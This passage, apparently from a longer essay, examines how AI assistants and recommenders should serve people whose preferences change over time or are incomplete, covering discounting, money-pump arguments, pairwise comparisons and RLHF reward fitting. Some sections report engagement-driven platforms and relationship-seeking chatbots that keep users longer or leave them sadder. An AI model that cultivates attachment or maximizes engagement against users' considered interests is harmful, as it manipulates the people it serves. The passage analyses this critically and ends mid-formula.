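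The assistant could also ask what she would pay for the last 2,000 birds if other people had already saved the rest. An offer of a few cents would suggest that each additional bird matters less to her as more are saved. An offer of $80 would rule that out, but it could be either a symbolic payment or a response to a feeling about one imagined bird, so the assistant would need to ask for her reasons. The bird questionnaire asked for reasons using a list that included "That's my household's value for protecting these migratory waterfowl" and the amount the household usually gives to environmental causes.

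The most useful question may be where she would send $80 she had already decided to give away. Suppose one charity would use it to save 20 birds and another, equally good in every other way, would save 2,000. If she doesn't mind which one gets the money, the number of birds is unimportant to her. If she picks the second, she cares about the number when deciding where to give, even though it hardly affects how much she gives, and those two attitudes are consistent. An assistant could serve both by keeping her contribution at about $80 and finding the project that saves the most birds with it, without settling what a bird is worth to her. A government deciding whether to require the nets has no fixed contribution, so it would still need to put a value on the birds.

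## Which self should decide when a person's plans change with time?

People can make opposite choices when only the date has changed. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, describes Norah, who chooses an apple when asked what she would like to eat in a week. A week later, when she can eat at once, she chooses a Snickers bar. The example comes from a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. Of the participants who had picked a healthy snack a week ahead, 62 to 82 percent switched to an unhealthy one on the day, depending on how hungry they were on the two dates.

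An assistant that shops for Norah has to order one snack or the other. Her preferences may be coherent on each day, as the woman's were in each of her three moods. They conflict only if the assistant needs a single ranking that holds on both days.

### How discounting produces reversals

Economists model such reversals by discounting, which means counting a reward for less the longer a person has to wait for it. If a reward is worth u when it arrives and is k weeks away, three common formulas for its value today are:

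- Exponential: δᵏu, where δ is a number between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic: u / (1 + hk), where a larger h means more impatience.
- Present-biased, or beta-delta: u if the reward is available now, and βδᵏu if it comes later, where β is below 1.

Exponential discounting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for every week of waiting, so the order of two rewards never changes as they come closer. The hyperbolic formula reduces the value by the largest proportion in the first weeks. The beta-delta formula is a simpler version that adds a single drop in value between now and later.

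Suppose a person can have a reward worth 10 on a certain day or one worth 15 a week later. The table compares the values of the two rewards.

| | Two weeks before | One week before | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 6.4 against 7.7 | 8 against 9.6 | 10 against 12 |
| Hyperbolic, h = 1 | 3.3 against 3.8 | 5 against 5 | 10 against 7.5 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 5 against 7.5 | 5 against 7.5 | 10 against 7.5 |

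The beta-delta discounter plans to wait for the 15 because it is worth 7.5 to her in advance, while the 10 is worth only 5. When the day comes, she takes the 10 because it is now worth 10 to her and the 15 is still worth 7.5, even though the rewards themselves haven't changed.

Norah may also switch because she is hungrier than she expected or has eaten apples all week. The assistant should then follow her later choice, because it rests on something she didn't know when she made the earlier one. It is harder to know what the assistant should do for someone who knew everything about the day in advance and still switches.

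### Siding with the planner

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed the best-known repair in 1999. They judge outcomes as the person would from an imagined earlier time, before she has any choices to make. In the formula, this means setting β to 1. The rewards in the example are then worth 10 and 15 at every date, so she should wait.

This long-run criterion leaves δ alone, so it allows people to be impatient. Someone with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5 values the two rewards at 10 and 7.5 on the day, and at 5 and 3.75 a week before. She prefers the first reward at both times, so the criterion gives no reason to stop her from taking it.

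Her case also shows another way to make the beta-delta discounter consistent. She could become as impatient in advance as she is on the day, and then she would choose the 10 at both dates. Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo, critics of paternalism in economics, object that a reversal doesn't show which degree of patience is the person's own. Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev have raised a similar worry, that economists who set β to 1 may be judging other people's welfare by their own degree of patience.

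For someone with her preferences, the long-run criterion is a much smaller change than halving a reward's value for every week of waiting. She now values a reward of 15 a year away at 7.5. With weekly halving, it would be worth almost nothing to her, and she would have little reason to save. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, which only doubles the weight of everything that isn't immediate and leaves her comparisons between future dates as they were.

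The planner's preference may still be wrong about the one comparison in dispute. She receives neither reward on the day she makes her plan, and O'Donoghue and Rabin use the imaginary vantage point of a self who never lives through a present. If some things are good partly because we have them now, the planner is badly placed to judge what is lost by giving them up. The program that treated Alice's stop at the donut shop as a lapse also favored the planner's preference.

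### Obeying whoever is asking

An assistant could instead defer to the present self and give her the 10 on the day. This assumes that no stage of a person's life has authority over another, and that she is the best judge of the moment she is in.

But a week earlier, the present self is the planner. If she tells the assistant to cancel the early reward and it obeys, her later self can't choose that reward on the day. The outcome then depends on which self instructs the assistant first. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse every request that binds a later choice, including a smoker's request never to buy him cigarettes, even if he later begs for them.

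### Giving every date a say

Some economists treat a person at different dates as several people and apply a Pareto rule: one outcome is better than another only if some self prefers it and no self prefers the other. The planner prefers 15 and the self on the day prefers 10, so neither outcome is better. Waiting becomes better once the later reward reaches 20, because the self on the day values it at half, or 10, and is indifferent, while the planner prefers to wait.

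The rule never overrides any self, but it settles very few choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that it can leave two options unranked even when nearly every self agrees. If the person had known about the choice for a year, their selves in all 52 earlier weeks would favour waiting, but the self on the day could still prevent the rule from ranking waiting higher.

The rule also gives odd results if it includes the self who exists a week after the day. If she cares only about what is still to come, she prefers any later reward, however small, to one that has already passed. Her veto would then prevent the rule from ever ranking taking 1,000 on the day above waiting for 1.

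Bernheim, who with Antonio Rangel proposed ranking options only where a person's choices agree, has since argued against the idea of several selves, which he likens to a mild form of multiple personality disorder. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights depend on the situation. He is therefore willing to accept partial answers. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the choice is framed, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

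By the same reasoning, a reward of 10 on the day is worth between 10 and 20 a week later. An assistant could turn down any later reward below 10 and wait for any above 20, but this range doesn't settle whether it should wait for the offer of 15.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is mainly about people whose values change over their lives, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should maximize a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose that in the example the planner from one week before and the self on the day have equal weight, and their utilities are on the same scale. The two rewards then tie, with 5 + 10 for the early one and 7.5 + 7.5 for the later one. If we add the planner from two weeks before, waiting wins by 22.5 to 20. Counting a self for each day instead of each week would add more planners.

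Weighting the selves' preferences settles cases that the Pareto rule leaves open, but Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose the weights. If each self sets her own, the self who plans and the self who later acts may disagree about the weights too.

Ferreira proposes that a past choice is evidence of what is good for Norah only if she says, when an adviser later evaluates it, that she would want herself to make it again. In his example, she says this about the Snickers a week after eating it. This avoids one weakness of the long-run criterion, because the person judging has experienced the temptation. But she is looking back from a distance, and her verdict could depend on which date the adviser picks. Still, asking her provides information that her choices alone do not. In a survey that Ferreira cites, 929 people said what they would choose in various situations and what they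 would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed 28 percent of the time.

### Does paying to be bound show which side people take?

People sometimes restrict their own later choices, which might show that they side with the planner. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They first asked 1,777 current and former clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27 percent were more patient about the later pair, as present bias predicts. But almost 20 percent were less patient, so some of the reversals were probably noise.

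The bank then offered 710 of these clients an account that paid no extra interest and locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. Of these, 202 (28 percent) opened one. Among women, those who had shown present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Among men, the difference was small and could be due to chance. After a year, clients who were offered the account had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, an increase of about 80 percent on their earlier balances.

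Opening the account shows only what the earlier self wants. What clients did once they could withdraw the money is more informative. Ashraf and colleagues report that 110 of the accounts with a chosen date reached it within the year, and that clients left the money in 109 of them. This suggests that the later self agreed with the earlier one, though some of these clients may not have bothered to collect the money, since half of all the accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2.

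Carrera, Royer and colleagues give more reason for doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019). They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Forty-nine percent chose the conditional offer, which can never pay more and so makes sense only for someone who wants the pressure. The researchers also offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent took those offers.

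Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the gym members who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though a person with one consistent plan would hardly want both. They checked that members had not confused the two kinds of contract, and conclude that many misjudged what the offers were worth to them. When they told members how often people at the gym overestimate their attendance, members became more aware of their own inconsistency and less likely to accept a contract to go more. Choosing one's own penalty can also backfire. In the savings experiment that *When Commitment Fails* describes, clients set the penalty for abandoning their plan, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money.

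The gym experiment includes a better measure of what people want from their future selves. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that for the incentive, she must want it to make her go more often. On average, members valued getting themselves to make one more visit at between $1.78 and $3.00. So they did side with the planner to some extent, although their choice of contracts was a poor guide to which of them did. But members gave these valuations in advance, and an assistant should also consider what a member thinks on an evening when she would rather stay at home.

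### Platforms that learn from impulses

Online platforms rarely ask people in advance what they want. They watch what people do, which gives most of the influence to the self acting in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which judges their happiness by how long they stay.

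The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each video or post, there is a probability p that system 1 carries on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and there is a probability q that its interest survives each item. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, for a user who visits at all,

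session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

system 2's utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

In both formulas, the first part comes from the items the user wanted and the second from those she went on to because she couldn't stop. If v is 2 and W is 1, some possible results are:

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | System 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
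| q = 0.8, p = 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can therefore be worth either 10 or nothing to the user, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which. If the platform raises p from 0 to 5/6, sessions double in length and it concludes that its users are happier. If it raises p any further, the user's expected utility falls below zero and she stops visiting.

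This explains why even a well-meaning platform could serve people badly. But Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, although one could also say that she has two inconsistent sets. The zero in the third row reflects only the planner's preferences. Counting system 1's enjoyment of the extra five items as well would give a higher number. The model shows that session length is a bad measure of what the planner wants, but it doesn't show that the planner should decide.

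To estimate moreishness, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media use, gives this approach some support. Its results fit their model, though they don't test its formulas. People's regret after a session had a correlation of 0.48 with how far they felt they had overrun their intended time, but only 0.20 with the session's length. Both regret and intended time were self-reported, so people who regretted a session may also have been more likely to say they had meant to stop sooner.

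Users can try to teach an algorithm what they want by refusing tempting content, which means giving up some enjoyment now. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to find when this is worthwhile. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and other users' habits lead the algorithm to recommend the singer. Refusing the singer is then worthwhile only if she looks more than 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort. If the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long and the effort of pressing the button counts as a loss of 1, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead. With or without the button, the planner succeeds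 only in people who are already fairly patient.

A platform could also deliberately side with the planner. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) designed a recommender system that estimates how enriching and how tempting each item is, then tries to maximize the enrichment people get from what they choose. Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't achieve this, because people may not get around to them. One of the three researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The system outperformed its competitors in simulations, some of which used real film ratings, but it hasn't been tested with live users.

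Anwar and colleagues describe the design decision as a choice of which "self" to serve, and suggest that platforms could let users make it when they sign up. They expect users always to pick the enriching system, because it serves the goals of the self making the choice. They are probably right, but that makes sign-up a poor time to settle the question, because only the self who plans ahead gets to decide, before facing any temptation.

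There are similar proposals for chatbots, which developers often train on people's immediate ratings. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for aiming at long-term well-being, including people's cognitive capacity and the health of their relationships. This goes further than serving the planner, since a patient person might plan a solitary life. *Position* (2026), another paper on training for well-being, lists the time horizon among the choices that learning from preferences leaves open. It adds that long-term outcomes require follow-up and are harder to turn into frequent training signals.

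Even with follow-up, the later answer may not be neutral. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with them. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points, so first impressions overstated how much people would like these versions later.

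But people who used the relationship-seeking versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month even as they came to enjoy the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to their psychosocial health. A developer who waits a month for users' considered opinion will be asking people whom the chatbot has already changed, and how much they like it may by then no longer match how much they want it.

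## Should an AI complete preferences that are incomplete?

Norah wanted the apple on one day and the Snickers on another, but each day she had a preference the assistant could follow. Someone else may know everything relevant about two options, think hard about them, and still rank neither above the other. If she accepts transitivity but not completeness as a requirement on her preferences, she has no incoherence to fix. An assistant acting for her still has to do something, and if its software requires a number for every option, it will rank the two even though she doesn't.

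### Undecided, indifferent, or without a ranking

Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one in law at £70,000 a year and one in graphic design at £40,000, and prefers neither. She may not have worked out her preference yet. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way when one compares them, so she can have preferences about jobs she has never considered, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having their sum in memory. She may also be indifferent, because she finds the jobs equally good. Or she may have compared them and found no ranking at all, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

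Philosophers distinguish a gap from indifference with the small-improvement test. Suppose the law firm raises its offer to £72,000. She prefers this to the old law offer, so if the old offer was exactly as good to her as the design job, she must now prefer law to design. If she still prefers neither, the original offers were not equally good to her. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example of each in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

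The test doesn't rule out ignorance. If the graduate has no idea whether she would enjoy legal work, an extra £2,000 may not settle the matter either. An assistant could supply the missing facts and see whether she then has a preference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some gaps would remain. The example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute and how his mother would fare, he would still have had to weigh one against the other. A minority of philosophers think instead that people in such cases just can't tell how the options compare.

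### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that the options in such cases are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and their values can't be compared in any other way. Either choice is then rationally permissible, so the graduate can take the job she happens to want.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the options can still be compared. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes two options as "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Typically, each is better in some respects.

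John Broome explains the gap by saying that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it has no sharp boundary. If the law firm's offer rose gradually from £20,000 to £200,000, design might be the better job at the start and law at the end. For some offers in between, it would be neither true nor false that law was better.

What an assistant should do can depend on which of these accounts is right. According to Chang, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin when they are incomparable or when the difficulty comes from vagueness. But she holds that it is never acceptable to settle a choice between options by coin flip just because they are on a par. An assistant that accepted this would have to hand the decision back to the graduate. Wang finds arbitrary picking entirely appropriate for minor choices, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but often inappropriate for a choice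 like the student's. This seems right, and it means that knowing how much a choice matters to someone may be more important for an assistant than knowing which theory of the gap is correct.

### A set of utility functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can give a higher number to whatever a person prefers, even if her preferences are incomplete. But the function also gives numbers to options she hasn't ranked, so nobody can recover her preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of functions. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, some set of utility functions represents them exactly. She finds one gamble at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high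 an expected utility.

One way such a set could arise, which Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes, is that a person regards several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. Suppose the graduate scores law 4 out of 10 for interest and design 7. She thinks a point of interest is worth somewhere between £5,000 and £15,000 a year, and no figure in that range seems more accurate than the others. Each figure w, in thousands of pounds, gives a utility function:

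u(job) = pay in thousands + w × interest.

| Value of one point of interest | Law at £70,000 | Law at £72,000 | Design at £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 90 | 92 | 75 |
| £10,000 | 110 | 112 | 110 |
| £15,000 | 130 | 132 | 145 |

All the functions rank the better-paid law job above the other law job, so she prefers it. They don't all rank law and design the same way, and the £2,000 raise doesn't change that. They would all rank law above design only if law paid more than £85,000, and below design only if it paid less than £55,000.

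Completing her preferences means choosing a single value of w. The seemingly neutral middle value, £10,000, makes the original offers exactly equal, so a raise of one pound would decide her career. The set has a milder version of the same problem, because it implies that her uncertainty ends at exactly £85,000. If Broome is right about vagueness, no such exact point exists.

### How many ways are there to fill the gaps?

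In niplav's count for three options, missing rankings accounted for most of the non-uniqueness. If a person has n options and ranks none of them against another, any strict order adds one preference for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and removes none, so all n! orders are equally close to her original preferences. There are 120 such orders for five options and 3,628,800 for ten. Someone repairing a cycle can compare which preferences each repair removes, but that comparison can't help choose among these orders because none of them removes any.

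An AI can't always avoid choosing an order by treating every gap as a tie, because the ties can contradict preferences the person does have. If the graduate's two law offers both tie with design, transitivity requires them to tie with each other, but she prefers the better-paid one. A completion that respects this preference can put design above both law offers, between them, below both, level with the better-paid one, or level with the other. Each of these five completions commits her to at least one preference she doesn't have.

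### The money pump for completeness

Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in preferences, like cycles, can cost people money. Thornley credits the simplest version of the argument to Chang. Suppose the graduate holds the law job at £72,000. Someone offers her the design job, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer the job she has. She then gets an offer of the law job at £70,000 and accepts for the same reason. She is back in the law job, earning £2,000 less than before.

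Unlike the professor in the dean's office, she never had a reason from her own preferences to make these swaps. Gustafsson agrees that the scheme is therefore a poor way to exploit people, because she might stop at design.

Thornley thinks she can protect herself completely by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up law at £72,000, she refuses law at £70,000 and keeps the design job. This doesn't require her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. It would do so only if she preferred law at £70,000 to design. But then both possible outcomes of the first swap would be worse than law at £72,000, so she would have foreseen this and not swapped. Sami Petersen has since worked out a formal version of this defence.

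Gustafsson objects that once she has given up the £72,000 job, it is a sunk cost. At the second offer, only the options still open to her should matter, and she prefers neither to the other. The mistake must therefore be the first swap, which a cautious person would refuse because it could leave her worse off and could not lead to anything she prefers to the £72,000 job.

But he then constructs a money pump that works against cautious people. Suppose a cautious person has the law job at £70,000 and knows that four offers will come, one at a time. Accepting any of them ends the series.

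1. Law at £69,000.
2. Law at £68,000.
3. Design at £40,000.
4. Design at £39,000.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her job at £70,000. Reasoning backwards from the fourth offer, she sees that she might accept or refuse it. If she refused the third offer, design at £40,000, she might therefore end up in design at £39,000, with no chance of anything she prefers to design at £40,000. So she would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between law at £68,000 and design at £40,000, and again she might choose either. If she refused the first offer, law at £69,000, she might therefore end up in law at £68,000, with no chance of anything she prefers to law at £69,000. So she accepts the first offer and loses £1,000 she could have kept.

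Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. After refusing design at £40,000, she wouldn't accept it at £39,000, and after refusing law at £69,000, she wouldn't accept it at £68,000. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to her present job or to design at £40,000, so she has no reason to pay for safety. The dispute depends on whether she may take past refusals into account. Gustafsson criticizes people who stick to plans against their own preferences, but this criticism is weak when she has no preference between the options in front of her. She has to pick somehow, and it seems reasonable to use a rule that prevents one kind of loss.

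The rule also leaves her preferences incomplete. It requires her to take design over law at £70,000 only if she has already refused something better than the law job. If those are the only two offers she ever gets, she can take either.

Thornley argues against the claim that advanced AI systems must end up with complete preferences because they would otherwise lose things they value. He also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, those money pumps are in doubt too.

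### Can someone gain by completing her preferences?

A person who accepts swaps between options she hasn't ranked is vulnerable to money pumps. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that a person who refuses such swaps also loses something. Such a person keeps mushroom pizza when she has mushroom, and anchovy when she has anchovy. Wentworth had previously argued that she need not lose anything by doing this.

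It uses two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no shared preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

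Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 20 and anchovy on 80. Each evening they get one offer to swap, either from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. With both vetoes, they never swap. If both gave up their vetoes, they would eat anchovy on 20 evenings and pepperoni on 80, and David would be worse off. So they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto and David has a one-in-four chance of losing his. On average they now eat anchovy on 80 evenings, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20. Both are better off on average, and once they know the result of the draw, a single utility function can describe their joint choices.

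The essay applies the same reasoning to one person whose competing values each have a veto. But the gain exists only in comparison with refusing every swap that isn't an immediate improvement. Someone who knew that pepperoni would follow could accept anchovy as a step towards it, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David are oddly short-sighted when they trade, given how carefully they plan the contract. They also say that the contract may fail if John and David expect different offers.

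Even where the contract works, David's one-in-four chance comes from how often each offer arrives. If they started with mushroom and anchovy equally often, David would have to give up his veto for certain. The ranking a person adopts to get such gains therefore depends on the menus she expects as well as on what she values.

### Hard choices for AI systems

Wang calls a choice hard if neither option is better and they are not equally good, and argues that AI systems designed as optimizers can't recognize such choices. Many of these systems combine their objectives in a weighted sum. Planning software in a self-driving car, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers set using test scenarios. The weighted scores rank every path, though nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

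Other systems list every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Such a list leaves law and design unranked, but it would also leave preventing the Holocaust unranked against having a piece of cake, since the cake does better on one objective. The list also doesn't show whether two options are tied or there is a gap in the preferences between them, because both options appear on it in either case.

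As a remedy, Wang suggests giving a system several reward functions with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when all of them agree. This applies Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set of utility functions to a machine, and it passes the small-improvement test. Wang has not built such a system, but the idea suggests that failing to recognize hard choices is a limitation of common designs rather than of AI in general.

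Wang also describes a "Resolution Problem". People can sometimes resolve a hard choice by reconsidering what they care about until they have a preference. Sartre's student would have partly remade himself by deciding to fight. Wang takes it as a fact that AI systems can't change their objectives on their own in this way, and doubts that people should want them to. This inability matters less for an assistant than it may seem, because the preferences it serves are the graduate's. Changing its own objectives until it favoured law would give her no reason to become a lawyer.

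Chang proposes that people resolve cases where the options are on a par. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project to develop the proposal with simplified models. In recruitment, for example, a system would flag two candidates as on a par and ask the hiring committee which values matter most in this case. The committee's answer would settle the choice and adjust the algorithm for later cases.

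The adjustment could fill in many rankings at once, so it matters what the answer meant. Wang notes that a person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. The choice looks the same in each case. A system that treats an arbitrary pick as a considered judgment will rank later options in ways the person never endorsed. Wang also points out that a self-driving car in traffic can't stop to ask.

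### What forced answers hide

Developers often learn what people want by making them choose between two options at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what these choices hide when a person judges by several priorities that can conflict, which they call internal pluralism. Most people are indifferent to whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but deciding whether it should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers produces conflict. If a person must answer both questions, her answers look equally decisive.

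Their model adds up the support for each option separately. In a simple case, let each priority j have a weight ω_j, and let d_j measure how strongly it favours the first option, with negative values favouring the second. Then

support for the first = sum of ω_j d_j over priorities that favour it

support for the second = sum of ω_j |d_j| over priorities that favour it.

If the two supports add up to less than some threshold, the person is indifferent. If their total is above the threshold but they differ by only a small share of that total, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a preference.

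Suppose the graduate gives pay and interest a weight of 0.5 each. Pay favours law by 0.8 and interest favours design by 0.7, so the support is 0.40 for law and 0.35 for design. She then compares two law jobs that are identical except that one pays slightly more, so pay favours it by 0.1. The support is 0.05 for the better-paid job and 0 for the other. The difference is 0.05 in both comparisons, so a standard model that uses only the difference treats them alike. With both thresholds at 0.25, Flanigan and Si's model classifies her as conflicted about law and design and indifferent between the two law jobs.

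Pairwise questions can also miss priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want an automated rule not to place a disproportionate share of harm on one group. Whom the rule should spare in one case then depends on whom it spares in the others, which a question about a single case leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons within single cases can't reveal some of these priorities at all.

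They also simulated people who had to choose between candidates with five features. When undecided, they either flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. A program that took their answers at face value misjudged their weights by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. On average, its choices were worse by only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the typical range between the best and worst candidates. In the worst cases, though, the loss was 17 to 39 percent of the largest possible range.

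Letting the simulated people say they were undecided made learning much faster. In one setting with frequent indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when answers were forced, on a scale that goes up to 2. Having them also say whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may use such an option to avoid thinking. Their program also chose its questions based on how much it could learn from the answers.

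These figures all measure how well the program recovered one exact set of weights, which is enough to rank every candidate. Flanigan and Si don't claim that a conflicted person would most prefer the result. Their simulations support asking about indecision even when the aim is a complete ranking, but they assume the weights exist. If the graduate has no exact rate between pay and interest, a program that reports £10,000 per point has supplied that figure itself.

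### When an assistant needs a fixed rate

The assistant has to choose between the job offers, since both will lapse if it does nothing. But having to choose between options doesn't show indifference between them, as Thornley says of agents in general. For a single choice, the assistant can pick one of the unranked options, tell the graduate that it did so arbitrarily, and infer nothing about her preferences.

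Repeated choices give a better reason to complete them. Suppose she would find it reasonable to pay anything from £10 to £30 to save an hour, and has no exact figure in mind. On Monday, the assistant pays £28 for a taxi that saves her an hour. On Tuesday, it refuses to pay £12 for a delivery that would also save her an hour. Each decision fits a rate in her range, but together they are a mistake. Paying for the delivery instead of the taxi would have saved the same time for £16 less, which is better at every rate she accepts.

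If the assistant had known on Monday about Tuesday's delivery, it could have planned for both. Often it won't know, but valuing her time at a fixed rate would still prevent the loss. At £20 an hour, it would refuse the taxi and pay for the delivery. Rates of £15 and £25 would prevent the loss equally well, but over a year the lower rate would leave her with more money and the higher rate with more free time.

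She could make that choice herself if the assistant showed her what each rate would mean. Wang describes a similar division of labour in research on liver transplants. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, identified those that no other rule beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among them. If the graduate has no preference among the rates either, the assistant can still use £20, as long as it tells her that it chose the figure and lets her change it.

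## Can an AI learn from inconsistent comparisons without forcing them onto one scale?

A fixed value for an hour of the graduate's time puts options she hasn't ranked into a single order. Developers of language models usually put human raters' judgments into a single order too. They show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such choices to fit a scalar reward, a single number for each answer. Some researchers now skip the reward and train on the comparisons directly, which lets them keep cycles in the raters' preferences.

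### Fitting one number to each answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, developers fit the reward with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, the probability that a rater picks y over y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))),

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. A program finds the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. Developers then train the model to give answers with high rewards without moving too far from where it started.

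Under this formula, the odds of picking y over y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)). If we multiply the odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A, the rewards cancel and the product is 1. The woman with the free evenings picks A over B 75 percent of the time, B over C 65 percent, and C over A 60 percent. Her odds are 3, 1.86 and 1.5, and their product is 8.4, so no rewards reproduce her choice rates. Any other formula in which she picks the option with the higher reward more than half the time would also fail, because no rewards can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward agrees with the direction of every majority preference.

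The best-fitting rewards for the woman are about 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B. They predict that she picks A over B 58 percent of the time, B over C 48 percent, and C over A 43 percent. An assistant that simply maximized the reward would book A every evening. The rewards rank the answers in the same order as HodgeRank because fitted rewards always rank answers by their average win rate when each answer can have its own reward and raters compare all pairs equally often (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

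An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers are on the list. If the assistant listed C three times under slightly different names, B's wins over C would count three times. B would then win 55 percent of its comparisons and get the highest reward, while A would win 49 percent. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the training data can affect the rewards. They also describe a proof that a simple reward model, which has to score all answers with one set of weights, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

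### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start with a preference model instead of a reward. This is a network that takes two answers and estimates how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then set up a game. Each of two players chooses a policy, which gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Both players draw an answer, and the one whose answer the rater prefers wins. Training looks for the policy

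π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

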